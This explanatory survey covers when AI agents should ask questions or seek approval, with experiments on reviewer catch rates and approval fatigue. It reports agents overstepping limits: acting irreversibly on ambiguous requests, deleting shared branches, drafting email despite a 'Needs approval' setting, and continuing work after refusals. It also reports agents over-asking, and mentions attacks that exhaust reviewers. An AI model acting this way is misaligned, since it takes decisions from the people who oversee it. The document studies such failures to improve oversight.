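Nearly every action depends on the goal. In one task, the user asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. The user wanted CSV, a plain table, but without clarification the models produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When the clarification came 10% of the way through the task, the agent wrote CSV from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format. Fewer actions depend on an input, and the agent can often find it without asking. For example, agents that didn't know which table held the customer records searched the database until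 they found it.

A late answer can do harm only because of how the agent uses it. In the formula for the value of information, a free answer never has negative value because the agent can ignore it, but real agents try to follow it. When some agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands, they rescaled what they had already written and sometimes introduced rounding errors.

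Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions of office tasks in which the agents could ask questions on their own initiative. The prompt included a warning that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Halfway is late to ask about the goal, at least on short tasks like those in MCP-Atlas. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may ask sooner.

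### Searching, asking or doing other work

An agent that lacks a fact can ask for it, search its records, or work on parts of the job that don't depend on it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a mathematical model to find the best order for these actions. In each period, the agent can make one search or do one unit of other work. It can also send a question and keep searching or working until the person is free to answer.

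Suppose the fact is in the records with probability $p$ and that, if it is there, each search finds it with probability $\alpha$. After $k$ failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

The denominator is the chance of $k$ failures in a row, either because the fact isn't in the records or because the searches missed it. The numerator is the chance that the fact is in the records, that $k$ searches missed it and that the next one finds it. With $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the first search has a 30% chance of success. That falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 2% after five, because each failure makes it more likely that the fact isn't in the records.

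If the agent has no other work, the best policy has two thresholds, both counted in failed searches. One determines when it sends its question, and the other when it stops searching while it waits for the reply. A waiting agent should search again as long as

$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c.$$

Here $c$ is the cost of a search, $\eta$ the cost of the person's time to answer, $w$ the cost of each period of delay, and $a$ the chance that the person is free in any given period. A successful search saves the person from answering and saves the agent an average wait of $1/a$ periods. With $w = \eta = 1$, $a = 0.5$ and $c = 0.1$, a waiting agent should stop searching after five failures.

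The threshold for asking depends on $\kappa$, the penalty for interrupting the person with the question. If $\kappa$ is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and search while it waits. If $\kappa$ is 3, it should ask after one failed search, and if $\kappa$ is 8, after three. If $\kappa$ is an extreme 60, it should search until it has failed six times. An agent that had already asked would stop at five, because a successful search could no longer prevent the interruption.

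Asking earlier can be better when an agent has other work to do. Consider an example with the same costs and $\kappa = 1$, in which one search is enough to show whether the fact is in the records, and there is a 50% chance that it is. An agent with nothing else to do has an expected total cost of 3.1 if it searches first and 3.3 if it asks first, so it should search first. With one unit of other work, the costs are 3.6 and 3.55, so it should ask first. The agent can do the other work while the person answers, whereas searching would delay that work.

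The advantage of asking first depends on being able to withdraw the question. If the person isn't free right away, the agent searches while it waits and cancels the question if it finds the fact. In this example, an agent that had to stop searching once it had asked would do better to search first. Wang and colleagues point out that withdrawal can also increase the demand on the person. Because the agent may be able to cancel the question, it asks sooner, and in this example the chance that the person ends up answering rises from 50% to 75%. When several agents share one person, the best question to answer first depends on all the others waiting.

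The model assumes that every answer is right, that the agent never works on a guess, and that it knows $p$ and $\alpha$, which real agents can only estimate. The agents in Gulati and colleagues' experiment did work on guesses, so late answers were worth less to them. An agent can avoid much of that loss by asking early and then doing only what doesn't depend on the answer. If the principal in the Atlas example also wanted the team's calendar updated, the agent should send its question about the folder first and work on the calendar while it waits.

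### The look-or-ask standard

These calculations require estimates of how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that needs neither. The rule draws on presupposition theory, the study in linguistics of what speakers take for granted. Someone who says "delete the old Atlas project folder" takes for granted that exactly one folder fits the description. A user can also state an assumption outright, for example by adding that the folder is empty.

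Under the look-or-ask standard, the agent may act only if every claim behind the act is in one of three states:

- Settled: what the agent has observed shows that the claim is true. For example, a search that lists every match has returned only one folder.
- Resolved: the agent has raised the claim with the user as an open matter, and the user has decided it or explicitly told the agent to go ahead.
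- Disclosed: the agent has told the user about the claim while the act can still be undone.

Formally, a claim $\varphi$ is the set of situations in which it is true, and the agent's evidence $\sigma$ is the set of situations that could have produced what the agent has seen. The evidence settles the claim if $\sigma \subseteq \varphi$, meaning the claim is true in every situation the agent can't rule out. It refutes the claim if the sets don't overlap. Otherwise, the claim is open. An agent should look when a read-only search can settle a claim and ask when none can. In the Atlas case, the search has already refuted the claim that only one folder fits, and the deletion is permanent, so the agent has to ask.

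The standard doesn't depend on how likely a mistake is. An agent that is 99.5% sure atlas-2023 is the right folder must still ask, even when the value of information favours deleting it at once. This will sometimes waste the principal's time, but it avoids relying on the agent's estimate of its own chance of error. That estimate may be badly wrong if the agent has seen one record and doesn't know that another exists.

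### What agents do about a second record

Zhao and colleagues tested agents on requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations are under that name. Each agent had a search tool, a tool for opening a record and one irreversible action. Each agent ran each of the 16 tasks five times for every version of the search. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent acted, for 36 earlier agents and for three models that were among the newest in October 2026.

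| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record, when only one exists | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both records | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the search left out the other record, even the newest models nearly always acted without asking. No agent could do better unless it asked every time. Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing the agent can read shows whether there is one record or two, it will act without asking equally often in both cases.

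A count of two records is enough to show that the request is ambiguous. Yet when the earlier agents saw the count and only one of the records, they acted in 54% of runs, compared with 20% when they saw both. The newest models always opened the other record and then never acted. More reasoning may help. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, from low to high increased how often it opened the other record from 8% of runs to 95%, and reduced how often it acted from 95% to 3%.

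With the note, the newest models were cautious even when there was only one record, acting in only 4–13% of runs. The standard requires this caution because the claim is still open, but it leads to many questions that turn out to be unnecessary. A tool that lists every match avoids these questions.

The earlier agents were better at noticing when the record they were about to act on contradicted the user. When the user said a folder was empty but the search found one item in it, the 27 agents that acted reliably on true claims went ahead in 28% of runs, compared with 67% when the user made no such claim. But a false claim that there was only one matching reservation made agents more likely to act, even though the search count was two. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier agents check claims about the record they will act on but tend to trust claims about other records they can't see.

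They also modified a retail customer service benchmark by adding a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request. When the lookup returned only the other customer's account, 13 earlier agents changed it or used its payment method in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. When the lookup returned both accounts, the rate fell to about 5%, but the agents often revealed the other customer's details. The lookup worked best when it returned no account until the user gave a matching street address. With users who knew their address, this led to no wrong changes, and agents completed about as many tasks as when there was only one customer.

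### HiL-Bench

In these tests, one search is enough to reveal the problem, but on larger jobs, gaps often appear only once the work is under way. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice such gaps. Half of its 300 tasks are software repairs and half are database queries. Each contains three to five blockers, which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory pieces of information that the agent can't find or guess. For example, one query is about "quick pit stops" in motor racing but doesn't define how quick. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

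The agent can put questions to a simulated human. A language model checks whether each question targets one of the blockers and, if so, returns the answer. Otherwise the agent is told only that the question is irrelevant. The score for asking, Ask-F1, combines precision $P$, the share of questions that target a blocker, with recall $R$, the share of blockers that the agent asks about:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

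An agent that covers 80% of the blockers but has a precision of only 8% scores 14.5%, so asking about everything doesn't pay.

At launch in April 2026, four leading models solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 5–39% when they had to ask for it. On the software tasks, they solved 67–85% with all the information and 1–9% when they had to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest Ask-F1, 57.5%, on the database tasks.

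Scores have risen quickly since then. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page now lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.33 and Grok 4.7 at 76.00. These are probably percentages of tasks solved, since the older GPT models' scores are close to their solve rates at launch. Opus 4.6 solved about 24% of all tasks at launch and now scores 38.33, so a change in the testing may explain part of the rise. Even so, agents can hardly ever solve these tasks without asking, so the top models must now be asking for most of the information they need. The scores don't measure how many needless questions they ask.

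### Missing the gap, acting anyway and asking too much

An agent may fail to ask because it did not notice that something was missing, or because it noticed and went ahead anyway. These two failures have different remedies. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and ask for something it could have looked up.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex mostly failed to notice the blockers in HiL-Bench. They asked about only 14–27% of them, and giving the models a way to ask barely changed the kinds of mistakes they made. Agents like these need help detecting blockers. Tools can provide some of that help, such as a search that lists every match. Another approach is to give detection to a separate agent. According to Wang and colleagues, *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) does this for coding agents by separating the detection of underspecified instructions from writing and running the code.

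On database tasks, Opus 4.6 often acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Elfeki and colleagues found this in 45% of what they call alignment failures when the model had no way to ask, and in about 40% when it could ask. Similarly, most of Zhao and colleagues' earlier agents could report the count of two when asked directly, but most of those still acted in at least a quarter of runs.

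In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between evidence and action in coding tasks where the instructions were clear but the agent couldn't proceed without outside help, for instance because the source folder was read-only. The agent collected enough evidence to know it needed help in 98.6% of these runs, but in 33.5% it kept going until it reached a limit, usually 80 steps. Adding a tool for calling a human, with instructions on when to use it, reduced the share of runs that reached a limit from 34.0% to 6.7%. The agents already had the evidence, so they needed an acceptable way to stop more than better detection, although one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool.

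Other agents ask too much. In Zhao and colleagues' study, when a search returned the only record that existed and so left nothing to clarify, Mistral Large 3 acted in only 8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 23%. In HiL-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59% of the blockers in the database tasks, almost as many as Opus 4.6, but only 36% of its questions targeted a blocker, compared with 54% of Opus's.

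A general instruction to be careful can reduce wrong actions but also stop agents from acting when they should. Zhao and colleagues added a line to the prompt telling agents to ask if several records fit or if a record contradicted the user. The rate of acting on a counted record fell from 54% to 9%, but only seven of the 36 agents became properly selective. Sixteen now acted in at most a quarter of the runs with one clear match.

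### Training agents to judge when to ask

Training can reduce both kinds of error at once. Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a model much weaker than the leading ones, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. On database tasks it hadn't seen, its Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% and the share of tasks it solved from 11% to 24%. On software tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 4% to 21% and the share solved from 1% to 7%. Training on either kind of task also improved results on the other, so the model had learned more than which facts database queries usually leave out. However, there were only 30 test tasks of each kind.

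The reward for asking seems to matter a great deal. In Ask-to-Act, a task that Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, a simulated household robot has to fetch an object such as "the cup" from a home with several cups. It can ask yes-or-no questions about the object's appearance, size and location. The researchers trained a small model with three different rewards:

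| Reward | Success in unfamiliar homes | Success with unfamiliar ambiguities |
|---|---|---|
| For finishing the task | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| For steps towards the right object | 34.9% | 16.5% |
| For finishing, for steps and for useful questions | 89.8% | 65.2% |

The robot never asked anything when it was rewarded only for finishing the task. It presumably never found the right questions by chance, so it had no successes to learn from. A larger model, or one that already asked sensible questions, might learn from that reward alone.

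The fully trained robot asked 2.6 times as many questions as it needed in unfamiliar homes. Ramrakhya and colleagues could control this by penalising only the questions beyond a set number. Robots allowed more questions asked more and succeeded more often, so a designer can choose how much of the user's time to spend on avoiding mistakes. In both experiments, though, the trainers knew exactly what information was missing, so they could tell useful questions from needless ones. They usually wouldn't know this for a real user's request.

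## What an approval request adds to information, and what it costs

Learning to ask good questions helps an agent only when it lacks a fact. Some actions also need permission, which the agent can't get by gathering more information.

### Permission without uncertainty

Suppose the principal has already explained that "the old Atlas project folder" means atlas-2023. The agent knows what is in the folder and that the drive has no recycle bin. But when setting up the agent, the principal told it to check before deleting anything permanently. A clarifying question would not help here, because no fact about the folder would change which action is best. The agent still may not delete the folder until the principal says yes.

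Approval changes who is responsible as well as what the agent may do. A principal who approved deleting a folder can't complain afterwards that the agent exceeded its instructions, but one who only answered a question about the folder's name can.

The reply to an approval request creates permission instead of reporting permission that already exists, so an agent needs the reply even when it can predict it. If the principal has approved the last 20 deletions of the same kind, the agent has good reason to expect another yes, but it doesn't yet have permission. Similarly, a bank can't cash an unsigned cheque, even if it is sure the customer would sign it. The principal may have wanted to decide case by case, and an agent that acts on a prediction takes that choice away.

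Access is not the same as permission either. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle agents' requests. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The software's limits allowed those changes, but the practitioner hadn't asked for them.

### Authority in the law of agency

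Courts have long had to decide what human agents, such as brokers, may do for their principals. Their rules are a useful analogy for AI agents because they separate what an agent knows from what it may do. The rules don't settle who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake, because a computer program cannot be an agent in law (Kleinberger, 2011).

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, defines an agent as having actual authority if it reasonably believes, when it acts, that the principal wishes it to act that way. The belief must rest on what the principal has communicated to the agent. An agent that worked out from a storage report that the principal would be better off without atlas-2023 would have a good reason to suggest deleting it, but no authority to delete it.

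Authority also lapses when circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. If the principal asks the agent to delete atlas-2023 and a colleague then starts saving new work there, the agent should check with the principal again.

The *Restatement* sets conditions for a principal's consent to acts that would otherwise breach the agent's duty of loyalty, such as using the principal's property for the agent's own purposes. The agent must disclose every fact it knows, or should know, that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must concern a specific act, or a specified type of act that both sides could expect in the ordinary course of the work. The same conditions suit approval requests for acts that don't usually raise a question of loyalty, such as deleting a folder. If an agent asks "OK to tidy up the drive?", a yes shouldn't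 count as permission to delete anything permanently, because the question doesn't mention permanent deletion.

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The law then generally treats the act as if the agent had been authorised from the start, provided the principal knew the important facts. But ratification is only useful if the principal is content with what happened. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, refusing to ratify the deletion won't bring the files back. An agent should therefore count on later approval only for acts it can undo.

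Information and permission are harder to separate when an instruction is ambiguous. In *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (1970), an escrow company was collecting monthly payments of $200 from the buyers of some land. A divorced man had told the company to pass his share of each payment to his former wife, as support for their three children. The buyers then paid off the remaining $9,749.31 at once, and the company sent the money to her without consulting him. A year later he learned that the children were in foster care and tried to stop the payments, but the money was gone. The Arizona Court of Appeals decided that his instructions were ambiguous about a lump sum and that the company "had a duty to call its principal for clarification".

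The court relied on a rule from the previous *Restatement*. An agent that cannot know an instruction is ambiguous may act on a reasonable reading of it, even if that reading is wrong. But an agent that should realise there may be conflicting readings ordinarily has no authority to act, and must contact the principal. *R. Rowland & Co. v. Leahy*, a case about a stockbroker's instructions, quotes the same rule, and Zhao and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their look-or-ask standard.

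Under this rule, an agent that has found two Atlas folders has no authority to delete either, even if it is 95% sure which one the principal meant. The test is whether the agent should have noticed the other reading. The word "ordinarily" allows exceptions, and a court would presumably ignore a far-fetched reading, but the rule sets no confidence level above which the agent may go ahead.

So an agent can lose permission to act because it is missing a fact, and a clarifying answer can restore that permission. When the user answers "The 2023 one", the agent learns which folder to delete and no longer has reason to doubt its authority to delete it.

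### Making a yes apply to one action

An approval is of little use if the agent can show the user one action and carry out another. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a program that prevents this. The program sits between the agent and its tools and records what the user has permitted.

The record contains the user's permissions, facts from trusted sources, and what follows from them. Each entry links to the entries it depends on. The program tracks separately whether an entry is up to date and whether the user has authorised it, and observing a fact never counts as authorisation. For example, if a shop's system shows that cancelling an order would refund $80, the agent knows the amount, but the user must still approve the cancellation and the refund.

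For a consequence $v$, the program works out the authority as follows:

$$\text{auth}(v)=\text{avail}(v)\times\begin{cases}\prod_u \text{auth}(u) & \text{if } v \text{ adds nothing new}\\[2pt] b(v)\prod_u \text{auth}(u) & \text{if } v \text{ must stay within a limit}\\[2pt] q(v) & \text{if } v \text{ needs its own approval}\end{cases}$$

Every term is 0 or 1. $\text{avail}(v)$ is 1 if the value is current, and the product runs over the permissions $v$ depends on. $b(v)$ is 1 if the value is within the limit, and $q(v)$ is 1 if the user has approved this version of it. If a user permits a flight costing up to $100, an $80 fare is authorised. If the fare rises to $120, the program has the new price but no longer has permission to pay it. A new kind of loss needs separate approval. For example, paying for a $348 flight with a non-refundable $500 certificate wastes $152, and the user's approval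 of the booking doesn't cover that loss.

When the agent proposes an action, the program goes through these steps:

1. It looks up everything the action depends on. If a business rule forbids the action, the program blocks it, and the user can't override the rule.
2. If a fact is missing, the program looks it up. If permission is missing, it shows the user the exact action and its consequences.
3. If the user says yes to what is on the screen, the program allows one execution. A general "OK" that it can't match to the displayed action has no effect.
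4. Just before execution, it checks that nothing the approval relied on has changed, and then marks the approval as used. If the agent has altered the action, the program treats it as a new one.

In the Atlas case, the approval screen would show the name atlas-2023, its contents, and a warning that nobody can restore it once it is deleted. The agent would need new approval to delete atlas-archive, or to delete atlas-2023 if someone had added files to it since the first approval.

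After each change, the program cancels only the permissions that the change affects, because asking again about everything would be safe but slow. For example, when one of two passengers changes their travel date, the other passenger's booking stays approved.

Wang and colleagues tested the program on simulated airline and retail tasks with three models. Without it, the agents took at least one unsafe action in 75 of 492 runs, and with it they did so in 8. In five of the six combinations of model and setting, agents with the program also completed at least as many tasks as without it. When the program sought approval only for the action itself, without asking about the consequences, the number of unsafe airline runs rose from 6 to 18 out of 150.

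A separate test changed the user's permissions or the facts before the agent acted. When the program reused old approvals without checking them, 14% of the actions it carried out were safe. When it discarded all earlier approvals and the user would supply at most four missing items, it reached the right outcome safely in 25% of cases. The full method did so in 92%.

Language models played the users in the airline and retail tasks, and they don't get bored or click without reading. The method also depends on a developer listing the important consequences in advance. If the developer forgets that the drive has no recycle bin, the screen won't show this.

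A refusal needs a clear scope too. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Looking for another route is often the right response to a refusal, but a principal who won't let an agent delete the atlas-2023 folder probably doesn't want it to delete the files one by one either. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach.

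### What should trigger a request

An agent can request approval because it is unsure about an action or because a policy requires approval for that type of action. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) similarly distinguishes actions with serious consequences from cases where the agent needs help with an ambiguity or priorities.

An agent's uncertainty is an unreliable guide to when it should ask permission. The agent that knew everything about atlas-2023 wasn't uncertain, but it still needed approval. An agent can also misjudge how sure it should be, as the newest models did in Zhao and colleagues' tests when a search hid a second matching record. A rule requiring approval for every permanent deletion would have applied regardless of how sure the agent was.

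Such policies usually depend on whether an action can be undone, how much harm it could do, whether it goes beyond the task, and whether it affects other people. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that replaces most approval prompts in Claude Code. A language model compares the agent's proposed actions with more than 20 default rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or affecting others. Reading files needs no check, and neither does editing files inside the project, because the user can review those edits later.

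The rules grew partly out of incidents at Anthropic. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. Neither agent seems to have been unsure enough to ask, but a policy about irreversible actions or other people's work would have stopped both.

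Practitioners look for similar things. Salerno and colleagues also surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 77% read requests more carefully when they involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, 69% were less willing to allow deletion, and two-thirds were less willing to grant a request that didn't fit the task.

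Whether an action fits the task depends on what the user asked for, so it can't be determined from a fixed list of dangerous commands. The type of action doesn't always predict its consequences either, since someone can delete a file and restore it from a backup. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a request should state whether the action can be undone and how.

Fixed policies also require approval for some harmless actions and miss dangers that nobody thought of, so uncertainty is worth adding as a trigger. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued for sending reviewers only uncertain or higher-impact actions.

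Users often have limited say over these policies. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Twelve of the proposals aimed to spare users effort, for example by letting them write rules in ordinary language or by predicting the rules from their requests. The commercial agents tended either to prompt users constantly or to leave decisions to a model with little explanation. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting and offered no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, had no permission settings.

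The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, although the user had chosen a setting called "Needs approval". When questioned, it said it had inferred permission from the prompt. That may have been a fair reading of the prompt, but the setting seemed to reserve the decision for the user.

Some systems also infer too much from a single approval. Two of the 21 proposals updated their policies from the user's individual choices and gave the user no way to prevent or reverse the update. Salerno and colleagues warn that even repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a settled preference.

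### The break-even catch rate

An approval request protects the principal only if the principal rejects bad proposals. The catch rate $r$ is the share of wrong or dangerous proposals that a reviewer rejects.

Take the earlier values for the Atlas deletion (10 if right, −100 if wrong, 0 for leaving both folders alone), and suppose the agent is 70% sure of atlas-2023 and asks for permission to delete it. If the principal approves every correct proposal and misses a share $1 - r$ of the wrong ones, the request is worth

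$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 100 \times (1-r) = 7 - 30(1-r)$$

before the cost of asking. This is positive only if $r$ exceeds about 77%. If asking costs 1, the catch rate has to be above 80%. With a less careful principal, the agent would do better to leave both folders alone.

Even with a perfect reviewer, the approval request is worth only 7, compared with 10 for a perfect answer to a clarifying question, because a reviewer who just says no hasn't authorised the right deletion.

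In general, if the agent has confidence $p$, the right action gains $B$ and the wrong one loses $L$, the break-even catch rate is

$$r^* = 1 - \frac{pB}{(1-p)L}.$$

| Agent's confidence in atlas-2023 | Catch rate needed to beat doing nothing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 70% | 77% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 95% | None, since deleting without review is already worth more than doing nothing |

The reviewer has to be more careful when the agent is less sure, so an approval request is a poor way to resolve an ambiguity. The agent should first find out which folder the principal means, then request approval once it is nearly sure.

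The calculation changes if the agent would otherwise have deleted without review. At 70% confidence, doing so is worth −23, and a reviewer with catch rate $r$ improves on that by $30r$, so even a careless reviewer is better than none. But if the agent would otherwise have left both folders alone, a careless approval leads to a deletion that wouldn't have happened.

At 95% confidence, review adds only $5r$, where $r$ is the catch rate. With a catch rate of 14%, review adds 0.7, so a request isn't worthwhile if asking subtracts 1. The agent still isn't entitled to skip a check that the principal has required, but this result suggests that the principal might want to relax the rule.

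### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what on. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.)

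The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well regardless of session length.

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, so the check and the testers together would have stopped 89.6% overall.

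Anthropic was studying its own product and published these figures to explain why it was making the check the default. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than someone protecting their own work. The dangerous command was meant to be obvious, and subtler ones might be even harder to catch. But a principal knows the folders, and so might spot the wrong Atlas folder more easily than a tester spots a bad command.

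The automated check also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history.

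In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action. Anthropic suggests that many people approve requests by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because most requests are harmless. If only 1% were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The experiment is better evidence, since the experimenters knew which command was dangerous.

Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look at plans more closely, which is plausible because a plan shows how the steps fit together and there are fewer plans to read. But someone who rejects a plan may just want the work done differently. The 39% also doesn't show how often users catch dangerous plans, because nobody knows how many of the plans were dangerous.

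Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

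Reviewers did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached and let through 94.1% of those the tasks required. They spent about 8 seconds on each request.

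The requests in Yan's experiment were probably easier to review than a long series of mostly harmless commands, because they were in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third were for something the user hadn't asked for. The errors were also less clear-cut. Participants approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, a $12 travel insurance policy 35% of the time and a public post about the trip 21% of the time. Someone who approved the insurance may have wanted it, in which case their approval authorised the purchase. The 59.6% therefore probably understates how often people rejected what they would have considered a mistake.

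As a rough guide to what such catch rates would mean, the table applies them to the Atlas request at 70% confidence:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Worth of the request before the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts | 5% | −21.5 |
| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | −18.9 |
| Yan's participants | 59.6% | −5.1 |
| Anthropic's automated check | 89% | 3.7 |
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | 7 |

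The figure for the automated check is the least likely to apply in other settings. The check can detect that a deletion is dangerous, but it can't determine which folder the principal meant any better than the agent can.

Showing people fewer requests made no clear difference in Yan's experiment. For a second group, a model approved 8 of the required actions and left the other 10 requests to the participants. They blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, a slightly lower share than the first group. However, both groups saw so few requests that neither had much time to get tired.

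A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were shown, compared with 40% in the first group. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Yan's data don't show why, but setting the rules may have made people feel protected, much as answering clarifying questions made people less critical in Zheng and colleagues' study.

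### Approval fatigue

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewing an agent's work makes people worse at reviewing it. The user has to judge requests, often many times an hour, while pursuing their own goal and following what the agent is doing. Because most requests are harmless, the user stops paying attention, loses track of the work and is poorly prepared for the rare request that matters. Mitchell and colleagues take this idea from Lisanne Bainbridge, who described it in 1983 as an irony of automation.

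The fall from 17% to 5% within a session fits this account, as does Salerno and colleagues' survey, in which a third of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Attackers could exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

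Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, which they present as a risk rather than something anyone has observed. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train models on them, the models may learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve without much thought.

Some proposals would reduce the number of approval requests by letting the agent work without approval inside fixed limits, or by having it finish a batch of related changes and show them together. Batch review suits changes that the user can still undo, but the user has to review a permanent deletion before the agent carries it out.

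Other proposals aim to make each review better. The software can stop before a risky step and offer alternatives. In the Atlas case, showing both folders with their dates would make a wrong proposal easier to spot. If the principal could also pick the other folder, the request would be worth up to 10 instead of 7, because it would include a clarifying question. People could also write down their own decision before they see the agent's proposal. That would be tedious for routine commands but might be worthwhile for a large payment.

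An organisation can also plant known errors among the requests, as Anthropic did in its experiment. It could then measure the share its reviewers catch and give them a break when that share falls. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the approval. The second suggestion is impossible to follow when the user is also the reviewer, as with most coding agents.

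These ideas come mainly from research on other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues didn't test them on people supervising agents. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Anthropic's figures cover single sessions, so they don't measure whether reviewers improve over months.

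The automated check catches 89% of dangerous commands and people catch 14%, which raises the question of why people should review routine actions at all. Mitchell and colleagues would use automated checks to supplement human review, but for routine actions Anthropic's evidence supports relying mainly on the check. However, the check can only apply rules someone has already set and permissions the user has already given. If the principal has never agreed to a permanent deletion, the check can block it but can't agree to it on the principal's behalf.

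Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. If the check handles the routine requests, those reviewers will be less tired when an important one arrives. They may still miss dangerous commands, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of them even early in a session.

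## What it means to hand a task over, and what is lost in the transfer

A reviewer who rejects a bad action prevents harm, but the task still isn't done. If the agent lacks the skill to find a better action, someone else has to take over. That person often arrives halfway through the work, knowing little of what the agent has learned.

### Who chooses the next action

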